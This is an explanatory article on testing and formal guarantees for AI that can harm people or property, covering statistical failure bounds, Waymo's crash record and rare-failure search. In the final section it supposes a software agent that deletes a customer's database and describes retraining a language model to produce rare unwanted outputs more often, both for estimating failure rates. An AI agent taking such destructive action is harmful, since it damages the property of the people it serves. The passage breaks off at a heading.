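# Testing and formal guarantees for AI that can harm people or property

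## AI decisions that can injure people or damage property

Safety assurance of artificial intelligence means showing, with evidence, that a system whose decisions can injure people or damage property is safe enough to use. These systems include driverless cars, aircraft equipment, household and delivery robots, and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Engineers did this kind of work for aircraft, cars and factory machines long before AI. The difference with modern AI is that developers mostly train a neural network on examples and then examine its behaviour, instead of writing the rules it uses to make decisions.

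Much of that examination consists of *sample tests*, in which engineers try the system in some of the situations it may encounter and infer how it will behave in the rest. These tests are good at finding common faults but reveal little about rare ones. The main alternative is a *formal guarantee*, a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set. However, the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and the deployed system may differ from that description.

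At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, as the incident database The Machine Record reports in *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, but a board member of the city's transport company said police must establish what happened.

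### Harm, hazard and risk

Standards differ on what counts as harm. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it broadly in its entry *harm* (2013) to include injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. The machinery standard ISO 12100 includes only "physical injury or damage to health", as quoted by the engineering consultancy Warren Forensics in *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022). Under that definition, a robot arm that wrecks a car without hurting anyone has caused no harm.

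The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on liability for defective products counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death and injury, for damaged property, and for destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. If a defective robot scrapes two parked vehicles, the directive covers the damage to a family car but not to a van that a plumber uses only for work. For AI systems, it makes sense to count harm to people, property and data together, since a software agent can do considerable damage without physical contact.

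Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A robot rolling into a traffic lane is one example. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity. Two robots that err equally often can therefore carry very different risks if one weighs 20 kilograms and the other 200. Risk also depends on the setting. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation supported, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but worse in the house of someone who needs assistance.

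A robot that crosses roads will always carry some risk. Standards therefore work with acceptable or *tolerable* risk, which Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013) bases on what a society's current values accept in a given context. An operator can measure how often a robot errs, but no test or proof can determine how much risk is tolerable, so people have to decide that.

Any claim about risk also needs an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, speeds, weather and times of day. Standards for driverless vehicles call this the operational design domain, a term that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the vehicle standard SAE J3016. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely inside the domain, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state,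 for instance by handing control back to a human driver. A developer who cannot show enough safety inside the domain may have to narrow it.

### One stop-or-go decision per crossing

A pavement delivery robot, for example, makes one decision at each road it reaches, using its camera images to choose "stop" or "go". A wrong "stop" delays it, but a wrong "go" can send it into a person or a parked car. A "go" counts as dangerous if the road was not safe to cross, whether or not a collision followed. The target is at most one dangerous decision per million crossings, or p ≤ 10⁻⁶, where p is the probability that a crossing in the operating domain involves a dangerous decision.

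The example is simplified, since a real robot would keep looking while it crosses. The target is a round number, not a regulator's limit. It limits only how often the robot decides wrongly, and risk also depends on how badly people are hurt.

The scale is realistic, though. In April 2026, Starship Technologies reported in *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) that its fleet had more than 3,000 robots and made over 125,000 road crossings a day. If that fleet exactly met the target, it would make a dangerous decision about every eight days. A single robot makes roughly 42 crossings a day and would need some 65 years to reach a million crossings. Someone who watched one robot for a whole career would probably see nothing wrong and still not know whether it met the target. Robots that run the same software also share its faults, which is why *Science of Safe AI* contrasts one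 bad driver with a fleet of vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same defect.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the developer sends the robot across 10,000 roads and records no dangerous decision. People describe results like this in at least three ways, each with a different meaning.

"No failure in n tests" describes only tests already run, so only a failure in one of those tests can refute it. If a robot is reported to have made 10,000 test crossings without failure, a video could refute the claim by showing that the robot pulled out in front of a cyclist on crossing 6,412 and nobody noted it. If the robot hits someone on its first day of service, the claim remains true because it covers only the test crossings.

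A *statistical bound* states that the failure rate is below p with confidence c, and it covers all the crossings that the tests represent, not just the recorded ones. A procedure with 95% confidence gives a true bound in at least 95% of repetitions with fresh samples, provided its assumptions hold. This does not mean that the robot is safe 95% of the time. One dangerous decision does not refute such a bound, because the bound allows for some failures. Five in the next million crossings would be strong evidence against a bound of 10⁻⁶, since a robot with exactly that failure rate would fail five or more times only about 0.4% of the time. The bound also depends on how the tests were sampled. If every test took place on a dry summer afternoon, the tests do not support a bound for the whole year, even if that bound happens to be true. *Science of Safe AI* lists this dependence on assumed input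 distributions among the main weaknesses of probabilistic guarantees, together with their tendency to miss rare events.

A formal guarantee is a claim that a property holds for every input in a specified set. For the robot, it might be that the network still outputs "stop" when the brightness of any pixels in a particular set of a thousand red-light images is changed by up to 1%. The claim includes no probability or confidence level. A single counterexample within the set refutes it, however unlikely that image is to occur, but a crash on an image outside the set does not. According to the same workshop report, such guarantees are strong but hard to get because the proof methods scale badly to large systems and need assumptions about the environment.

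Converting one claim into another takes extra information. Suppose a proof covers 99.9% of the crossings the robot will meet, and the target is a failure rate below one in a million. If the robot failed at every remaining crossing, its failure rate would be one in a thousand, a thousand times the target. A robot that meets the target could still fail every time at a particular junction, as long as it seldom goes there, so the average rate can understate the danger to people who live near that junction.

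In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) proposes a record format that would make such mix-ups harder. Engineers would record each property of a system with its value, their degree of confidence in that value, and its provenance (a requirement, a measurement, a proof or somebody's judgement). If they entered only "safe at crossings", the confidence and provenance fields would be empty.

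### Why learned components strain older assurance

Engineers build conventional safety software from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. They split it into smaller requirements, write code for each, and then check the parts and the whole against the requirements at each level. They often draw this process as a V, with design down the left side and testing up the right. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the car industry's standard ISO 26262 assumes that a component's safety requirements are completely specified. Under aviation's software standard, developers trace requirements to code and code to requirements so that they can justify every line of code on board, according to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021).

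A learned component is hard to check against a specification because its requirements come partly as examples. Nobody has a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, which is much of the reason for using machine learning. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, but a training set contains a finite number. The rule "Stop for any person in the road" covers a person in a carnival costume, while fifty thousand labelled photographs may not include one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) acknowledges that loose requirements are an attraction of machine learning in general, but treats them as a serious problem for rare events such as safety incidents. Developers following the guidance must still write concrete safety requirements for the component and test it against them.

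Requirements for a neural network are hard to trace even when they are clear. The network's behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights that training adjusts together, and no line of code contains "stop for wheelchairs". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a team can trace that requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the parts of the network that deal with wheelchairs. The team can therefore show that it has covered particular examples, but not that the robot meets the requirement in general. The paper describes two partial remedies. The team can link more tests to each requirement, or write a more modest requirement that specifies which cases the system can and cannot detect. A more modest requirement may limit where the robot can operate. For example, a robot that cannot see people behind parked vans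 may have to avoid every street with parked vans.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older toolkit still applies to machine learning. A review of car-software safety methods by Salay and colleagues, summarised in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), found that about 40% of the methods did not apply to machine-learning models. Shaw cites the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman, who goes further. In Koopman's view, the V model no longer works for machine learning, which deals in probabilities and lacks the rigour that the model relies on. That seems right for the network itself but too strong for the whole robot, because engineers can still specify and check its brakes, power supply and motor controller in the old way. For the learned part, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that assurance will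 need statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate.

### Gaps between a passed test and a safe system

A robot can pass every test and still be unsafe for several unrelated reasons. A developer has to address each of them in the *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

The simplest reason a tested system can still fail is that the tests left out the situation in which it fails. If Starship's explanation is correct, the Tallinn incident may be an example. Darkness, bright advertisements and awkwardly placed signals are each common, but such conditions can combine in far more ways than anyone can test. Better-chosen tests miss fewer dangerous situations, and a proof misses none within the set of situations it covers.

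Conditions can also change after the tests. The developer may have sampled the town fairly in spring and computed a sound bound, but by winter the council has installed new signals, there is snow on the kerbs, and the fleet has expanded to a city with trams. *Science of Safe AI* describes statistical methods as brittle under such shifts. *In-service monitoring*, the collection and reporting of failures after release, might help, but more tests under spring conditions would not.

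Sometimes the system does exactly what the specification requires, but the specification is wrong. Shaw retells a forty-year-old example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor under the rule that it should keep every controlled variable unchanged after a fault. It had just opened the valve that let in catalyst when something went wrong. The system engineers had meant variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken the rule to mean the valve setting, so the software left the valve as it was and the reactor overheated. Testing the software against the programmers' reading of the rule, or proving that it followed that reading, would not have revealed the error. The delivery robot could fail in the same way. A specification that only forbade it to run into people would have permitted the events in Tallinn, where the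 injured people were standing inside a bus.

Finally, the system that runs may differ from the one engineers analysed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows computers failed. Shaw puts the estimated damage at over five billion dollars. The company had validated its last code release in February, and that code had worked for months, but the July release was data. A robot developer could make the same mistake by proving a property of the full network and then shipping a compressed version or fitting a new camera. Proofs about motion also depend on a *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings. If that model is based on approaching cars braking at a rate they can achieve only on dry asphalt, the proof no longer applies when it rains.

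## What a sample of tests can show

Suppose the delivery robot makes a dangerous decision with probability p at each crossing, and that the crossings are independent. The probability that it completes n crossings without a dangerous decision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that exactly meets the target of one in a million would complete the developer's 10,000 test crossings without a dangerous decision 99% of the time. A robot whose probability is 100 times higher would still do so 37% of the time, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two robots.

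To get a statistical bound at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer finds the failure rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of all passing. This means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n tests without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 10,000 crossings support a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the target. Reaching the target takes about 3 million crossings without failure. One robot making 42 crossings a day would need 196 years, while a fleet the size of Starship's would need 24 days.

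If the robot makes one dangerous decision, the developer needs a longer test. The chance of at most one failure in n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. For a failure rate p of one in a million, the test needs about 4.7 million crossings if it allows one failure, and about 6.3 million if it allows two. The developer has to choose the number of crossings and allowed failures before the test starts. If the developer plans for 3 million crossings, sees one failure and then continues to 4.7 million, a robot that fails at a rate of exactly one in a million has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

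Good robots can also fail the test. One that exactly meets the target fails the 3-million-crossing test 95% of the time, and one ten times better than the target still fails about one time in four. A developer who wants to pass has to make the robot much better than the target.

### Road deaths and aircraft software

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

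The figure is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles for two more demanding claims, and repeated the exercise for injuries and crashes:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
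| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is so large because a 20% difference between two very small rates is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A car that really was 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing after 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance after 11 billion. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. The mileages in the table mean that a developer can learn about crashes and injuries from a test fleet, but about deaths only from cars already in wide use.

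Aircraft software has a stricter target, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the critical systems on board. By the rule of three, establishing a bound of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of testing with a single copy.

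The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, over a million years, to see a failure. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

Extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves as engineers remove its bugs may not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs would so rarely cause failures.

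Systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. A robot that makes 42 crossings a day seems to be a candidate, which is part of the appeal of simulation, though simulating the crossings requires further assumptions.

### What earlier evidence can add

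Before testing a robot, the developer already knows how the team built it, how earlier models performed and what the engineers have proved about its parts. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this knowledge to state a degree of belief about the failure rate before the test, then update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who starts with no useful belief about a system's reliability. After the system has run for t hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is one half. If a fleet has made 3 million clean crossings in 24 days, this assessor should give even odds on another 24 clean days. An assessor who wants to expect a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must have expected roughly that many before the test, so the test adds almost nothing.

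So the belief needs good grounds, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual grounds were good enough. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that chance is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the next system falls short. A proof can also contain mistakes, and if it is wrong, the assessor has learned nothing from it about the failure rate.

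A more recent method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, requires much less from the assessor than a full Bayesian calculation, which needs a probability for every possible failure rate. People tend to fill the gaps with a convenient curve, and when the data contain very few failures, the choice of curve can decide the answer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask only for one or two statements that an assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this goal". They then search all the beliefs that fit those statements for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

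Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the robot's rate is at most one in 100 million, a goal a hundred times stricter than the target. The least favourable belief puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the target, where clean crossings are the weakest evidence against a bad robot. The odds that the robot is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. That takes about 755,000 clean crossings, a quarter of the number needed under the rule of three. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 5.2 million, and one who is 50% sure needs about the same number under either method.

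Zhao and colleagues applied the calculation to the death rate in the RAND report, again with a goal a hundred times stricter. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death were enough, compared with 275 million in the report. With 10% prior confidence, 476 million were needed. The results are not exactly comparable with the report's, because "95% confidence" in the RAND report describes how often the procedure errs, whereas Bayesian confidence is a degree of belief about the particular car being tested.

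No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the car is safer than that. A single failure also greatly increases the miles needed. After one death, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A standard calculation that starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The assessor needs a basis for the 90%, and a developer's general faith in a neural network is a poor one. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. This is reasonable if the subsystem catches most of the learned part's mistakes.

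### Four assumptions behind the number

All these figures depend on the tests resembling actual use. The robot's tests are representative if night, rain, trams and badly placed signals occur in them about as often as they will in use. If a tenth of its crossings will be at night but it has been tested only by day, it could complete 3 million test crossings without an error and still err at one night crossing in a thousand. Its overall error rate in use would then be one in 10,000, a hundred times the target.

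Weapon scanners at school doors show how hard it can be to get a representative sample. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday metal objects, and hundreds of American schools installed them. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had made unsupported claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that someone then used to stab a student. After staff raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv settled, so no court tried the allegations.

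Students bring plenty of laptops and ring binders to school on ordinary days but almost no weapons, so a fair test of such a scanner requires testers to bring the weapons themselves. The result then depends on how many guns and how many knives they choose, what size these are, and whether they are in a pocket or at the bottom of a full bag. Nobody has a reliable count of what students carry, and a student who knows that the scanner misses certain knives can bring one of those. A bound on the miss rate from planted weapons therefore applies only to that collection of weapons. A false-alarm rate measured at a stadium is also a poor guide to the rate at a school, because a stadium crowd carries different things from a queue of pupils.

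Evidence from one setting can count in another, but with less weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones under the conservative method.

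The next assumption is that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why failures cluster. A vehicle may drive into conditions that it handles badly and stay in them for a while, or an early error may corrupt the software's memory and make the next error more likely. Repetition causes a related problem. Suppose that the 3 million crossings took place at 500 junctions, and that the robot either always copes with a junction or never does. The developer then effectively has closer to 500 tests than 3 million, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 500 for a new town.

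Dependence between test results can have unexpected effects. Salako and Zhao found cases in which assuming independence did no harm, and others in which a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. This may be because a record with no failures also fits a system whose failures come in long bursts, the first of which has yet to begin, whereas a few isolated failures make such a system less likely.

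The software should also stay the same, but it rarely does. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. Starship's fleet would need 24 days to collect its 3 million crossings, so with a release every two weeks it would never finish a test. A bad fix can do any amount of damage, but most updates change little, so discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new testing an update requires. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can reuse all of them. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles with the new version, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version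 needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version itself but can judge the new one only by comparison.

Finally, the count includes only failures that someone notices. A dangerous "go" decision causes no damage and draws no complaint if there happens to be no traffic. If reviewers catch only half of such decisions, 3 million crossings with none recorded support a bound of two in a million, and the developer needs 6 million to reach the target. The scanners have the same problem, since a missed knife that stays in a bag all day is never counted.

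Some failures are hard to judge even with a full recording. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that either lets a car carry out its planned manoeuvre or steps in. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and the answer depends on their simulation. Salako and Muhammad also show that when a log records needless interventions and missed dangers alike as "failure", even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

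### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest published record of this kind. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo later updated its safety data page to cover 271.3 million miles up to the end of June, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

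The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the areas where the taxis operate. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets but not motorways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human figures by where its taxis drive most. It counts every crash in which another party or object touched a moving or stopped taxi in traffic, whoever was at fault. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't correct the figure for serious injuries, and this omission, if anything, favours the human drivers.

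The 95% reduction is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55, which implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the count varies only by chance, 3 observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the human benchmark is also exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, with 95% confidence. The count could still rise a little, because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report.

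Figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta the reduction in serious crashes is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A driver no better than average would have had none about 15% of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using the crash reports that companies filed with the federal road-safety regulator from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76%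 lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. IIHS judged the crashes independently, but the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

The record supports only a modest conclusion about deaths. Waymo includes them with serious injuries rather than reporting them separately, because it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a significant result. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to the RAND report's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city driving, since it includes motorways and country roads. A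 large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, because much the same crashes cause both, but it is not a direct measurement of deaths.

Koopman notes that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It also concedes that the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. The company pools data from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it says that a separate review decides whether each new release is ready. The pooled record is therefore good evidence about Waymo's past service as a whole, but only indirect evidence about the version on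 the road today.

Another objection is that many of the taxis are empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes across all operators involved an unoccupied vehicle. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones, and empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that gap. Empty vehicles do distort the comparison of injuries per crash, but most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

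Jang found further problems with the federal data. Operators tow away a vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even after light damage, so towing makes some minor driverless crashes look severe. Operators also write the accounts of their own crashes. When Jang used a language model to read those accounts, it identified the driverless vehicle as the striking party in only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that it was. Researchers who rely on the written accounts may therefore underestimate how often driverless vehicles are the striking party.

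### Cars that passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 incidents in which a Waymo taxi drove past such a bus, though no one was hurt. In December, Waymo issued a recall of about 3,000 vehicles, which consisted of a software update. It had already updated the cars once, and the district reported further incidents after that first update.

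Waymo's crash figures do not reveal this fault, because stopped school buses make up a tiny share of a taxi's miles and a car that passes one usually hits nobody. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Austin up to June 2026, where human drivers would have had between 3 and 4. But the whole fleet shares the fault, so the mistake recurs whenever the same circumstances arise, and it always endangers children on their way to or from school. Koopman calls such concentrations of danger "risk hot-spots" and argues that they matter for public acceptance even when the average is good.

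A developer can look for failures by applying the rule of three to one kind of situation at a time. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped school bus in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 encounters without a mistake, and another 300 after any update that might affect the behaviour. Staged encounters on a test track could supply many of these. This method works only for situations that someone has thought to test.

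## Finding rare failures and bounding how often they happen

If simulated streets are as uneventful as real ones, the robot will easily handle the crossings in nearly all the runs. A developer can instead use *importance sampling*, which makes difficult crossings more common in the simulator and then corrects the result to account for their increased frequency.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and Q(x) the probability with which the developer simulates it. Each failure counts with a weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so a situation simulated 50 times too often counts for a fiftieth. The estimated failure rate after n runs is

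p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. On average this equals the true rate, as long as Q leaves some chance for every situation in which the robot can fail.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses on red only when three conditions coincide: glare on its camera, an illuminated advertisement behind the pedestrian signal, and a green light for cars right beside it. Each occurs at one crossing in 100, independently of the others, so the robot fails at one crossing in a million. The developer runs simulations in which each condition occurs with a probability of one half, still independently. One simulated crossing in eight then has all three. To correct for making the conditions more common, the developer weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. In 800 simulated crossings the robot fails about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.000008 /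 800, or one in a million. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need about 114 million crossings to be as precise.

The calculated error of 9% is only right if the robot has no other way of failing. Crossings with none of the three conditions make up 97% of real crossings but only about 100 of the 800 simulated ones. By the rule of three, 100 crossings without a failure can only bound the failure rate at 3 in 100. If the robot also failed at one crossing in 10,000 for some unrelated reason, there is a 92% chance that this failure would not occur in any of the 800 runs. The estimate would then be about a hundredth of the true rate, but the calculated error would still be 9%.

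Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that allows for failures nobody has seen. The team includes a researcher from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, and DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the method as "find, target, certify". A statistical model first learns where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions seems to lie. The testers then draw a share α of their runs from the suspect region and the rest from ordinary operation, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

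p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results. In a simulation of a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs the method gave a bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% from plain sampling.

That is a modest gain, and failures that happen more than 1% of the time are not very rare. For rarer failures, the last term of the formula dominates. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/n, however well the testers choose their runs, so a bound of one in a million takes at least 8.6 million simulations. The rule of three needs only 3 million if the robot fails in none of them. Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate from a few hundred runs when the developer knows where the failures are, but this bound doesn't rely on that knowledge and still needs millions.

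Software agents raise the same problem, since an agent might delete a customer's database once in a billion runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of a language model to produce a chosen rare output more often. They then sample from the copy and weight each sample by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For outputs with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples. The models were small, and the researchers used particular words in the output as stand-ins for failures because they could work out the true probability of those words independently. They also warn that the samples can look consistent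 even when the copy has missed a whole way of failing, because those failures never appear in the samples.

### Searching for failures

Often a developer just wants to find failures to fix them. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between looking for any failure, looking for the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. *Adaptive stress testing* is a method for finding the most likely failure. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as errors in the measured position of another vehicle, and learns by trial and error to cause a crash. It gets a higher reward for disturbances that are likely to occur in reality, and it is penalized if the run ends without a crash. The method's best-known early use was testing a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft by searching for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision. *Co-simulation-Based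 Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

Most studies of this kind tested simple academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search methods on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the test, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the simulator adds errors to the vehicle's perceived position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. One method, adaptive stress testing, caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs after training, but the collisions followed a single pattern and required rather unlikely errors. The other method repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30% of its error patterns and trains a generative model on them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these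 were more varied and much more likely. The truck could not have braked in time in four of the nine, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

The 95% measures how well the search program had learned to cause crashes, and none of these percentages is a failure rate for the truck. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs put that rate below 0.15% under the assumed errors, but they don't show how the truck fails. A developer needs the search to repair the planner, and weighted or random runs to estimate how often the fault would cause a crash. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the failures may lie among inputs the program never tried. In that case, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading the tests evenly over all possible inputs.

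*Subset simulation* finds rare failures and estimates how often they happen by dividing a rare event into steps. A crash might require the robot to come within two metres of a cyclist, then within one metre, then to touch the bicycle. If each step has a one in 100 chance of happening once the previous step has happened, the crash rate is one in a million. The tester can estimate each step's probability from a few thousand runs by restarting from the cases that came closest to a crash. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that companies already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables. The method also depends on near misses leading up to crashes, and a robot that misreads a signal may crash without any.

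### Accelerated traffic

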